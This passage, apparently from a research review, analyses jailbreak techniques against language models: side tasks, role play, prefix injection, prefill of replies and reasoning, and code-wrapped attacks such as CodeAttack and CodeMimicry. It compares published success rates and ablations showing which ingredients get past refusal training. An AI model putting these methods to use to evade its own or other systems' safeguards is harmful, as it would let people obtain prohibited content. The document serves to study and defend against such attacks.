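Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had learned to recognize the risks of running outside code or translating arbitrary input. They don't test this explanation, and it would be hard to test with a single translation prompt. The fall from 76% to 20% shows how two models responded to that one prompt, and a different translation prompt might have produced quite different results.

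The study also uses Cliff's delta to compare each model with its own March 2023 release. For outcomes that are either success or failure, this statistic equals the drop in the success rate. On GPT-3.5, the success rate of character role play fell by 30 percentage points between March and June, while the rates for the side tasks fell by between 2 (programs) and 17 (logic). On GPT-4, role play fell by 40 points and translation by 56, but programs fell by only 32, continuation by 23 and logic by 16.

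The paper's text describes the side tasks as getting more effective over this period, which contradicts its own averages. Their effectiveness mostly fell, but by less than that of role play. Mismatched generalization would predict this smaller drop if OpenAI had trained its models mainly against the popular role-play prompts, but the comparison includes only five or six side-task prompts.

The exact number of attention-shifting prompts is uncertain because the two versions disagree. The 2023 percentage works out to five. The 2024 diagram shows six, five of them combined with pretending, while the 2024 text gives 14. The text seems to swap the figures for attention shifting and privilege escalation, since the four side-task patterns have only eight labels in total, too few for 14 prompts.

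### How common side tasks are in larger collections

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources across Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them in places meant for jailbreaks. Only 79 of the jailbreaks came from Jailbreak Chat, which stopped updating after May 2023.

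Shen and colleagues highlight the strategies of prompt injection, privilege escalation, deception and virtualization (setting up a fictional world or system), which are often combined. None of these is itself a side task, although a prompt that uses them can contain one. The jailbreaks were long, averaging 555 tokens, which leaves room for several techniques.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, collected 448 jailbreak prompts from similar sites and sorted them into five categories. Side tasks fall mainly under "structured response", a category of 42 prompts (9.4% of the collection) that covers translation, text continuation and program execution. Simulating another AI model accounts for 218 prompts and role play for 141.

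That 9.4% only approximates the share of side tasks. Yu and colleagues use "translation" for prompts that ask for the answer in an unusual language, such as Pig Latin, which the attacker then decodes. Their "text continuation" prompts supply the opening of the model's response, as prefix injection does, and the category may not cover a half-finished study guide about *Jane Eyre*. Some of the 37 prompts in their "hybrid" category may contain side tasks that the 9.4% leaves out. The figure is close to the 6.41% from 2023, but the two collections overlap, since both draw on Jailbreak Chat.

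Yu and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 with 161 prohibited questions. They sampled the questions to save money and generated five responses to each. Human annotators graded every response from 0 (refusal) to 3 (detailed answer). Structured-response prompts had the lowest success rate of the five categories at 20%, compared with 24% for role play, 27% for simulated AI models and 29% for hybrids.

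This measure counts anything except an explicit refusal as a success. It would count a response that explained a program and ignored the question, although Liu and colleagues scored such responses as failures. Even with this looser scoring, structured response ranked last. But the differences are small, and the structured prompts were much shorter, averaging 117 words compared with 293 for the whole collection. Yu and colleagues found that longer prompts tended to succeed somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.21), so length may explain part of the gap.

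#### What people try when they start from scratch

Posted prompts are a selective record because users share what worked for them and copy one another, and Yu and colleagues filtered out prompts with negative votes. To see how people come up with jailbreaks, they recruited 92 participants, half of whom rated themselves as knowledgeable about jailbreaking. All of them tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They could make as many attempts as they liked and saw no example prompts beforehand. Half of the participants could also use ChatGPT to help write the prompts.

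Most of the novices (39 of 46) began by asking directly, which never worked. When participants moved on to known strategies, they most often used disguised intent, role play and simulated AI models. The researchers' final list of strategies does not include side tasks.

One novice did try an attention-shifting prompt, claiming to need practice in telling real news from fake and asking for detailed examples of both. Yu and colleagues classified this as disguised intent because it gives an innocent reason for the request, but it also replaces the request with a different task. The goal may have mattered too, because writing a news story is already a writing task, so participants had less reason to wrap it in another one than they would have had with a factual question.

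#### Newer collections

More recent collections come from organized attack exercises rather than public forums. Giarrusso and colleagues ran one at Sapienza University and describe role play as one of the most used approaches. Their category for overload and misdirected attention also includes very long prompts and requests split into fragments, so it is a poor measure of side tasks.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers who had worked against deployed safeguards. Some came through Anthropic's bug bounty, and others from the British and American government AI safety institutes. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise the request and the response, and the rest use techniques such as role play, prompt injection and automatically generated suffixes. The researchers chose the set for broad coverage, so its proportions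 don't show how common each technique is, even among experts. Still, neither of the 2023-era schemes has a separate category for ciphers, and categories built from forum posts may fit expert attacks badly.

### Which ingredient does the work

Suppose a reader tells the library assistant to play a retired professor dictating a study guide, pastes in the first half of the entry on *Jane Eyre*, and adds that professors never refuse. The assistant writes the ending. A collection would record one success for a prompt with a side task, which here is finishing the entry. But the role or the ban on refusing might have been enough without that task. Testing this would require removing one ingredient at a time and running the prompt again.

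Yu and colleagues removed or changed parts of the most effective prompt in their collection, a role-play prompt. Removing either the description of the character as immoral or the instruction never to refuse cut the success rate by almost half. Renaming the AI character made little difference. Removing the demand for detail made the worst responses less detailed but had less effect on how often the model complied. They ran this test only on requests for misinformation. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested a side task this way.

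A prompt's exact wording also affects how often it works. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of "Do Anything Now", a well-known prompt that tells ChatGPT to play an AI without restrictions. Version 5.0 worked in 93 of 200 attempts, and version 9.0, posted less than two weeks later, worked in all 200. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI starting to block the older versions.

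Shen and colleagues found more direct evidence that a prompt's history affects its score. Most of the jailbreaks they collected worked less than 10% of the time on the November 2023 release of ChatGPT. But when they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. A public prompt may therefore score low only because the developer has already seen that prompt.

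A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by measuring the same systems with and without each technique. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, found that two categories had the highest average success rates. One was role play and templates, and the other was "wrappers and schemas", which put the request inside a structured format. By contrast, structured response ranked last in Yu and colleagues' study, though that category probably covers different prompts from wrappers and schemas. The benchmark also found that jailbreaks can backfire. For sexual content, the systems gave unsafe responses to 20.3% of plain requests but only 17.7% of jailbreak attempts.

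## Tests of continuing a partial answer

Most collected prompts mix several techniques, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of a half-written answer. Researchers can test that effect by giving a model the start of an answer and changing nothing else. The three ways to do this measure different things.

### Three ways to start an answer

A reader can paste half a study-guide entry on *Jane Eyre* into the chat and ask the library assistant to finish it. The reader can also ask directly how the novel ends and tell the assistant to begin its reply with "In the last chapter, Jane". Wei and colleagues tested this kind of request, which they called prefix injection. Alternatively, someone can supply those words as a prefill.

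Anyone with a chat window can try the first two, but the assistant still writes its own first word, so it can refuse immediately. Prefill requires an open-weight model or a programming interface that allows it. The supplied text can be a few words of agreement or several sentences of the answer, which *J-Anchor* (2026) calls a deep prefill.

Prefill is the stronger test of refusal training because it removes the easiest point at which to refuse. A prefill test measures what the assistant does after a compliant opening, which remains unknown if it declines to finish the study guide. The test also leaves the wording of the request unchanged. But most chat users can't prefill, so a high success rate doesn't mean they could get the same output.

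### Asking for an opening and supplying one

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, compared the second and third situations on the same six models, all available through APIs. They used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. In one condition, the prompt asked the model to start with a particular phrase. In another, the researchers prefilled a fixed, compliant opening. In a third, they prefilled irrelevant text to check whether any prefill would have the same effect.

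They also ran ReNeLLM with and without the fixed prefill. ReNeLLM is an automated attack that rewrites a request and sets it inside a constructed scenario. The table gives the share of requests for which a judge model found harmful content.

| Model | Asked for an opening | Irrelevant prefill | Fixed prefill | ReNeLLM | ReNeLLM with fixed prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 57% | 82% | 92% |
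| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 6.2% | 49% | 76% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 0.2% | 1.9% | 37% | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.2% | 7.9% | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4% | 1.2% | 4% | 64% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.8% | 3.5% | 12% | 38% | 73% |

Asking for a compliant opening worked on at most six of the 520 requests, while supplying one worked on up to 91% of them. The reason may be that models rarely write such an opening themselves. DeepSeek V3 complied 57% of the time when the opening was supplied and 0.6% of the time when the prompt only asked for one. If it would have continued its own compliant opening as readily as the supplied one, it wrote such an opening only about 1% of the time. This estimate is rough because it depends on just three successes.

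In 2023, Wei and colleagues had a higher success rate with prefix injection, which worked on 28% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used different requests and a different phrase, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in success came from better training.

Li and colleagues also tried an optimized prefill, in which a second model rewrites the opening after each failure until the judge records a success or the attempts run out. The success rate was 99.6% on DeepSeek V3 and 85% to 88% on the two Gemini models, but only 12% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates count a success on any attempt, whereas the rates in the table come from a single opening. The Claude models' replies often stopped after a few words, so Li and colleagues suspected that a separate filter was cutting them off. If so, the low Claude figures partly measure the filter and are weaker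 evidence about refusal training.

### How far into a reply refusal training reaches

A success rate shows whether a model went on to refuse after a compliant opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, also measured how much refusal training had changed the model at each position in a reply, by comparing the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models.

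The comparison used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, with a harmful answer to each that the researchers had generated with a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At every position $k$ in an answer, both versions of a model received the instruction $x$ and the answer's earlier tokens $y_{<k}$. The researchers then measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were, using KL divergence:

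$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two versions give identical probabilities, and it is large if the chat model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model.

Take the library assistant, again with invented numbers. Suppose it gives a 99% probability to "I" as the first word of its reply, as in "I'm sorry", while its base model gives 10%. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is

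$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.10}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90}\approx2.2$$

Now suppose both models have received "In the last chapter, Jane", and the assistant assigns 60% probability to the next word of the true ending while the base model assigns 55%. The divergence is about 0.005, so the assistant's prediction is almost exactly the same as its base model's.

Qi and colleagues found much higher divergence at the first few tokens than at later ones in both model families. They conclude that refusal training mostly affects the opening of a response.

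The chat model can still switch to a refusal even when the divergence at each later token is low. Suppose it has a 1% chance of switching at each token, and the base model has a 0.01% chance. The divergence is only about 0.04 per token, but over 100 tokens the chat model has a 63% chance of switching. Small differences can add up over a long reply, so the success rates are needed as well.

The researchers supplied the first few tokens of each harmful answer as a prefill, let the chat model write the rest, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it received only the instructions. The rate of harmful answers rose to 42.1% with 5 supplied tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

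Nearly three-quarters of the total increase came from the first five tokens. The rate barely changed after 20 tokens, even though a longer prefill also reveals more of the answer, which might have kept raising it. This fits shallow refusal well. But 43% of the replies still didn't count as harmful after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. The real model's refusal was much less shallow than that of the invented library assistant, which returned to refusing only 5% of the time.

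The researchers also ran the reverse test, making the base models start with a refusal. Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 14.4% when the reply started with "I apologize", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". With the same two openings, Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%. Neither base model had gone through refusal training, but both could usually finish a refusal that was started for them, as Lyu and colleagues assume in their argument about later tokens.

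How far into a reply the effect reaches depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) made a similar token-by-token comparison of standard direct preference optimization and a staged version, using 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly, averaged over three models. The staged models also resisted prefill better. Qi and colleagues likewise made Llama-2-7B-Chat much more resistant by retraining it on replies that start harmfully and then refuse.

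### Newer open-weight models

The choice of opening can change the result a great deal. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tried three simple versions of an agreeable opening on the first 100 AdvBench requests and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The success rates were 22% for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had seemed the least likely of the three models to comply with the plain requests, so how often a model refuses those is evidently a poor predictor of what it does after a compliant opening.

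A minor formatting change to the usual opening raised the rate on Qwen3-8B from 61% to 98% but made little difference on the other two models. None of the three normally starts its replies with "Sure", even for harmless questions, so the usual opening may not suit them. A model that resists this one prefill hasn't necessarily learned to recover.

Gemma-7B's lower rate seems to come from recovering partway through a reply. It often started to comply and then abruptly refused, sometimes without a coherent transition. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw all three models do this, Gemma most and Qwen least, but they report it as an impression and give no count. This behavior is a problem for any version of shallow refusal in which the opening of a reply determines whether the model refuses.

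They also tested whether text has more effect in the assistant's turn than in the user's. They used GCG, the automated search for strings that stop a model from refusing, and placed the strings in one turn or the other. Success rates were up to 64 percentage points higher with the assistant's turn on Llama-3.1-8B, but the two searches had slightly different target replies. When the target was the same, the gap almost disappeared on Gemma and Llama but remained clear on Qwen. Location may therefore matter less for these strings than the first comparison suggested.

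Struppek and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 50 open-weight models from six providers and 179 requests from ClearHarm, which focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table shows some of their results under the strict rule that both judges must accept the same response. The "Best of five" columns compare the most successful prefill strategy, with five tries per request, with the most successful group of five tries without a prefill. The other two columns count a request as successful if any of 115 tries worked.

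| Model | Plain, best of five | Prefill, best of five | Plain, any of 115 | Prefill, any of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 28% | 82% | 66% | 98% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 1% | 88% | 1% | 97% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 1% | 43% | 2% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct 80B | 6% | 87% | 7% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking 80B | 1% | 32% | 1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 70B | 30% | 92% | 63% | 96% |

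Among other families, the best strategy reached 74% on GLM-4.7 and more than 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking and the full DeepSeek-R1. Most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models already gave many harmful responses over 115 tries without prefill, and prefill often raised their rates above 90%. DeepSeek-R1 also gave harmful responses to 83% of the requests over the same number of tries without prefill, so prefill added much less than it did for Qwen3-2507 Instruct, which rose from 1% to 97%.

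Larger models weren't generally safer. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, attack success over 115 prefilled tries rose with size, from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion.

Struppek and colleagues also compared the strategies across six recent models. On average, a generic offer to help succeeded on 20% of requests, an offer that named the request on 47%, and the best strategy, which imitated an internal system message, on 74%. Openings that disrupted the text, such as by reversing it, did badly. So agreement alone is a fairly weak prefill, and an opening does better when it establishes the subject and makes the rest of the answer seem expected. The half-finished study guide also does this, but in the user's turn.

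Some of these figures depend heavily on the judges. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best strategy scored 88% according to one judge and 97% according to the other, but only 32% when both had to accept the same response. The equivalent figures for Qwen3-Next Instruct were 89%, 99% and 87%. The reasoning model's apparent robustness comes largely from requiring both judges to accept the same response, and it isn't clear why they disagreed so much more about this model. Neither judge checked whether the answers were correct.

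### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it has more opportunity to change course. A prefill can go at the start of either the reasoning or the answer.

The "Thinking" models in the table are harder to jailbreak with a prefill than their "Instruct" counterparts, but developers trained the two types differently, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Qwen3 allows a better comparison because the same model can run with or without reasoning. On the 14B version, the best prefill strategy succeeded on 55% of requests when Struppek and colleagues placed it in the reasoning, and on 89% when they skipped the reasoning and placed it in the answer. On the 32B version, the rates were 82% and 91%.

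Reasoning didn't make Qwen3 safer in every respect. Over 115 plain tries, the 32B model produced harmful output for 66% of the requests with reasoning and 9% without. Struppek and colleagues count harmful material in the reasoning as a success even if the final answer refuses, and in several model families successful prefills typically produced this combination. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies the same mismatch between reasoning and answer. If a product hides the reasoning, its users may see only the refusal, but anyone running an open-weight model can read the reasoning too.

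OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted prefills in its reasoning unusually well. It produced harmful output for 25% of requests over all 115 tries, and usually explained briefly why the request broke the rules and then refused. This protection came from the reasoning. When Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, the rate of harmful output rose to at least 99%. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the prefill. A prefill written specifically for this model, which imitated its safety check but with the wrong verdict, succeeded on 92% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only about 5 points.

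#### Supplying the reasoning, the answer or both

In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested the effects of supplying text in the reply and in the reasoning separately on three recent commercial models. They planned 1,800 cases, with 100 AdvBench requests under six conditions for each model. The reply had no supplied opening, a fixed one, or one written for the request, and they tested each option with and without supplied harmful reasoning.

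| Supplied opening, no supplied reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Written for the request | 83% | 56% | 1% |

Harmful reasoning alone had almost no effect on any of the models. Adding it to a supplied opening raised the success rate to as high as 99% on some models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every combination. DeepSeek V4 Flash graded all the responses, including its own. One researcher regraded 100 of DeepSeek's responses by hand and agreed with its grade in 92 cases.

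The comparison isn't quite equal across models because only DeepSeek's interface let the researchers edit the model's actual reasoning. For the other two models, they wrote an imitation of the reasoning at the start of the answer, so those results don't show the effect of editing those models' real reasoning.

Other experiments suggest that supplied reasoning can do more than this. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 requests that a small distilled DeepSeek-R1 model normally refused. They changed the model's activations to make it write compliant reasoning, then removed the change and had it answer from that reasoning. It complied with 48 of the requests. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), four distilled DeepSeek models continued from the start of an unsafe model's reasoning, and their average safety score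 fell by 36.4%. Continuing from the first 200 words of a safer model's reasoning raised the score by 91.7%.

These models were smaller and older than those Brůna and colleagues tested, which may be enough to explain the difference. The source of the reasoning could also matter. Yang and colleagues reused text that the model had written itself, while Brůna and colleagues took theirs from an unrelated uncensored model and added a closing line meant to stop further thinking. Their target model then started a new answer, which it could still open with a refusal.

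A model might also resist prefill by noticing that someone else wrote part of its reply. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by inserting text into models' reasoning or answers and asking them about it. Brůna and colleagues say this ability varies across models but is emerging in recent Claude models. They describe Haiku's resistance as consistent with the ability, but they didn't test whether Haiku had noticed the prefill.

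### Do plain requests to continue a text still work?

No published test seems to report a separate success rate for simply asking models from 2025 or 2026 to finish a harmful story or article. The figures in older studies come from a handful of prompts tested on 2023 models, and several of those prompts also used role play.

The nearest evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues asked six models, the newest from early 2025, to begin their answers with a particular opening. This almost never worked on any of them, but the prompt left the harmful question undisguised. ReNeLLM, which both rewrites the request and supplies a scenario, worked on 38% to 90% of requests to the same models. Because it does both, its success can't be credited to continuation. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found that a cue to continue was much more effective after the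 end of the user's turn than inside it, but they tested only Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

A proper test would use the same fragment and the same judge in all three situations. The researcher would ask a current model to finish the half-written study guide, ask it to begin its reply with that half, and supply that half as a prefill. If the attack succeeded much more often in the first situation than in the second, changing the task would have an effect beyond that of the opening words.

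### Is prefill evidence about side tasks?

One objection to using any of these results is that prefill isn't a side task, since the original question stays in place. Prefill also removes the decision that matters most to a chat user, whether the model agrees to start answering. A high success rate with prefill could therefore apply only to people who control the software, and not to someone who pastes half a study guide into a chat window.

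The usual reply is that both depend on the model's tendency to continue text coherently, which Dotsinski and Eustratiadis give as the reason prefill works. The base models also showed this tendency when they kept refusing after someone had started a refusal for them.

Tests on base models also show that prefill does more than get past refusal training. Struppek and colleagues tested Qwen3's 14B base model, which hasn't been through the usual post-training. With the best of five tries, it gave harmful answers to 34% of plain requests and 89% of prefilled ones. A base model may respond to a question with something other than an answer, and a prefill makes clear that an answer comes next. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) similarly attributes most of prefill's effect to ordinary text continuation, based on experiments on activations.

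So the two kinds of attack probably share a mechanism, but the success rate of a prefill can't be used as an estimate of a side task's, or even as an upper limit on it. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fixed prefill worked on 4% of requests, while ReNeLLM, which supplied no opening, worked on 64%. A side task has to get the model to start complying and then keep it going, whereas a prefill skips the first step. Unless the fixed opening was exceptionally poor, then, rewriting the request must also have made the model less likely to turn back after it had started. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also suggest this. The fixed prefill worked on 12% of requests and ReNeLLM on 38%. If they had worked independently, at least one of them would have succeeded on about 45% of requests, but used together they succeeded on 73%.

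## Tests of code tasks

A jailbreak can involve code in two ways. The code may only frame a request for prohibited prose, as in the imaginary program that prints the ending of *Jane Eyre*, or the prohibited output may itself be code. Suppose the library has also trained its assistant not to write scripts that reserve every copy of a new novel within seconds of its arrival. If a reader asks for such a script but describes it as a routine software update, the script is what the reader wants, so the assistant would be writing code even if the reader asked plainly.

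Wrapping a question in code lets researchers test for mismatched generalization by checking whether a model that refuses the question in English also refuses it in code. A high attack success rate on requests for malicious code doesn't by itself reveal a gap between formats, because the model may also be bad at refusing the plain request.

### CodeAttack

*Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early wrapper that split sensitive words into pieces. In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) count this as a text-based attack. To get further from the kind of text that refusal training covers, they turned the whole request into an unfinished program for the model to complete. The program stores the request, recovers it with a function and leaves space for the answer.

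The tests varied how the program stores the request. One version keeps the whole sentence as a string. Another stores the words one at a time in their normal order (a queue), and a third stores them in reverse (a stack). In the stack version, a question about how *Jane Eyre* ends would start with its last word.

Ren and colleagues sent the 520 AdvBench requests to eight models, with one try per request, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

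| Model | Whole sentence | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Reported average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The average attack success rate rose as the input looked less like prose, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that refusal training generalizes poorly to unfamiliar input. But switching from a queue to a stack raised the success rate on only three models, Claude 2 and the two versions of GPT-4, where the average went from 32% to 82%. On the other five models, the average fell from 90% to 75%.

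Llama-2-7B had the largest drop, from 88% to 54%. When the words were in reverse order, the smaller models often lost track of the task and treated the first word of the request as the whole request. This fits mismatched generalization in the same way as GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure with Base64.

The rise on the stronger models is harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues ranked the three forms by intuition, without measuring how far each is from the training data. Reversing the words also breaks up any harmful phrase, so the models may have failed to recognize the request. An explanation based on diversion would therefore predict the same rise.

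CodeLlama-70B gives clearer evidence for mismatched generalization. It is a version of Llama-2-70B with further training on code. The whole-sentence form succeeded on 93% of requests to it, compared with 40% for Llama-2-70B. Both models received the same readable sentence, so hiding the request can't explain the difference. The extra training may have improved the model's ability to work in code without teaching it to refuse there. But the two models may also have had different safety training, which could explain the gap.

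#### Changing parts of the program

Ren and colleagues then altered the attack and tested it with 50 requests on four models. In one test, they removed the function that recovers the request and put a comment in English in its place. With the whole-sentence form, the success rate fell from 92% to 60% on Claude 1 and from 24% to 2% on Claude 2, but rose slightly on GPT-3.5.

When this version failed on GPT-4 or Claude 2, the model had often replaced the harmful task with a harmless one. For example, it turned a request for a fake news story into a list of healthy eating habits. In these cases, the model had presumably detected something wrong with the original task, even though the task was inside a program.

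Another test switched the programming language from Python to Go, which raised the success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. Ren and colleagues attribute this to Go being rarer in training data. But switching to C++, which they class as popular along with Python, raised the rate to 72%. Rarity can't explain that increase, so it probably doesn't explain the one for Go either.

Ren and colleagues also put an unrelated sorting program in front of the attack. This raised success from 32% to 42% on the November version of GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2. When they put the same program in front of a plain request, success stayed at 0% on both models. They conclude that training on code biases models towards completing it, and that this bias outweighs safety. This is a competing-objectives explanation, although their main argument is about mismatched generalization. The evidence for it is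 limited, since the increase on GPT-4 comes from five more successes out of 50.

#### A later rerun

In *BreakFun*, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025) reran CodeAttack on twelve mostly newer models with requests from JailbreakBench, another public test set. Success rates averaged 36% for the whole sentence, 40% for the queue and 56% for the stack, so the order stayed the same.

The stack's advantage again came from only some of the models. On five models that the researchers used through an API, average success rose from 29% with the queue to 76% with the stack. On seven open-weight models that they ran locally, it fell from 47% with the queue to 41% with the stack. The local models had 7 to 20 billion parameters, so they may have had more trouble putting the words back in order. Companies that offer models through an API can also filter prompts, and reversed words might get past a filter that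 catches the normal sentence. If so, part of the stack's success would come from weaknesses in the filters and would be little evidence of how well refusal training works.

### CodeMimicry

CodeAttack uses one template for every request, so developers can learn to recognize it. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) uses a second model, DeepSeek-R1, to write a new program for each request. Part of the program is unfinished, and the comments describe the missing part. If the target model refuses or gives a weak answer, DeepSeek-R1 receives the response and revises the program, for up to five attempts in total.

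The main test used 50 AdvBench requests and eight commercial and open-weight models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 chat scored each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The attack succeeded on 75.5% of requests on the first attempt, 88.2% within two attempts and 96.25% within five. On 70 requests from HarmBench, another test set, its success rate averaged 96% and was lowest on Claude Sonnet 4, at 74%.

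The table includes four of the ten other attacks that Liang and colleagues ran on the same models. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the request in ordinary language. EquaCode combines an equation with code completion, and CodeChameleon combines code with an encrypted request.

| Model | PAIR | CodeAttack | EquaCode | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 36% | 82% | 94% | 90% |
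| GPT-4.1 | 18% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 chat | 18% | 6% | 84% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 20% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 4% | 24% | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 20% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 62% | 70% | 48% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 44% | 88% | 80% | 98% |
| Reported average | 34.25% | 28.25% | 78.25% | 85% | 96.25% |

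CodeAttack did far worse here than in its original test. Developers may have trained newer models against it, but other differences could also explain some of the drop. The judge was stricter, and the table gives only one CodeAttack figure per model, even though results varied greatly with the form of storage in the rerun by Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas. CodeChameleon also dates from 2024 and still averaged 85%, so age alone doesn't make a code attack fail.

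CodeMimicry's lead over CodeChameleon depends on its extra attempts. Its first prompt succeeded 75.5% of the time, below CodeChameleon's average. The comparison with PAIR is fairer because both attacks used DeepSeek-R1 as the attacking model and had at most five attempts. CodeMimicry still succeeded nearly three times as often, which suggests that something about its prompts works better than ordinary language.

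#### Is the code responsible?

CodeMimicry's prompts contain more than code. They also include instructions to complete the program, with wording that discourages refusal. Liang and colleagues changed these instructions and measured the effect on GPT-4o:

| Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 90% |
| Paraphrase of the full instructions | 72% |
| Short request to complete the code | 40% |
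| No instructions, only the code | 36% |
| Full instructions without the wording against refusal | 32% |

Removing the wording that discourages refusal cut the success rate by almost two-thirds. Without it, CodeMimicry did no better on GPT-4o than PAIR, which uses no code, so the code form can't explain the 90% by itself. Wei and colleagues classed refusal suppression as a competing-objectives technique, and the drop suggests that competing objectives are an important part of CodeMimicry's success. It would help to know how often the same wording works with a plain request, because a low rate would mean that the code and the wording work together.

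The program also contains a lot of English. When Liang and colleagues automatically removed the comments, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 20% on GPT-4o and from 98% to 26% on Llama 3.3 70B. They take this as evidence that the comments are an important channel for the attack. But the comments may be where the program explains what to write. If someone deletes the only line that mentions *Jane Eyre*, the library assistant can't give away the ending, even if it wouldn't have refused.

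Unlike the tests on Claude 2, this study found no sign that rarer programming languages are more dangerous. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks using Python, Julia and Java each succeeded 98% of the time, and those using Go succeeded 96% of the time. Attacks using Python also needed the fewest attempts. But with success rates this close to 100%, the test could hardly have detected an advantage for the other languages.

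Liang and colleagues also tried to fill the supposed gap in coverage by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 500 CodeMimicry prompts and 100 harmless code samples. The attack's success rate on new requests fell from 90% to 62%. Mismatched generalization predicts some improvement, but one might expect a larger one if missing examples were the whole problem. However, the 500 prompts came from only 50 requests, so the model may have learned too little about other subjects.

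Finally, they ran the programs the models had written and found that 97% worked. This shows that the models had completed the coding task, but not that the harmful information was correct, because a program can run even if the text it prints is false.

### What the successful prompts look like inside the model

To find out why some of these prompts work, Liang and colleagues compared the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three sets of 50 prompts: CodeMimicry prompts that had succeeded on the model, prompts that it had refused, and harmless code. They recorded the activations at each layer for the last token of the prompt, just before the model generates its reply.

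The three sets overlapped in the earlier layers. From layer 16 of 32 onward, the refused prompts formed a separate cluster, while the successful prompts stayed close to the harmless code.

The researchers then defined a direction that separates refused prompts from harmless code. If $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{safe}}$ are the average activations for those two sets at a given layer, the direction is

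$$v=\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}-\mu_{\mathrm{safe}}}{\left\|\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}-\mu_{\mathrm{safe}}\right\|}$$

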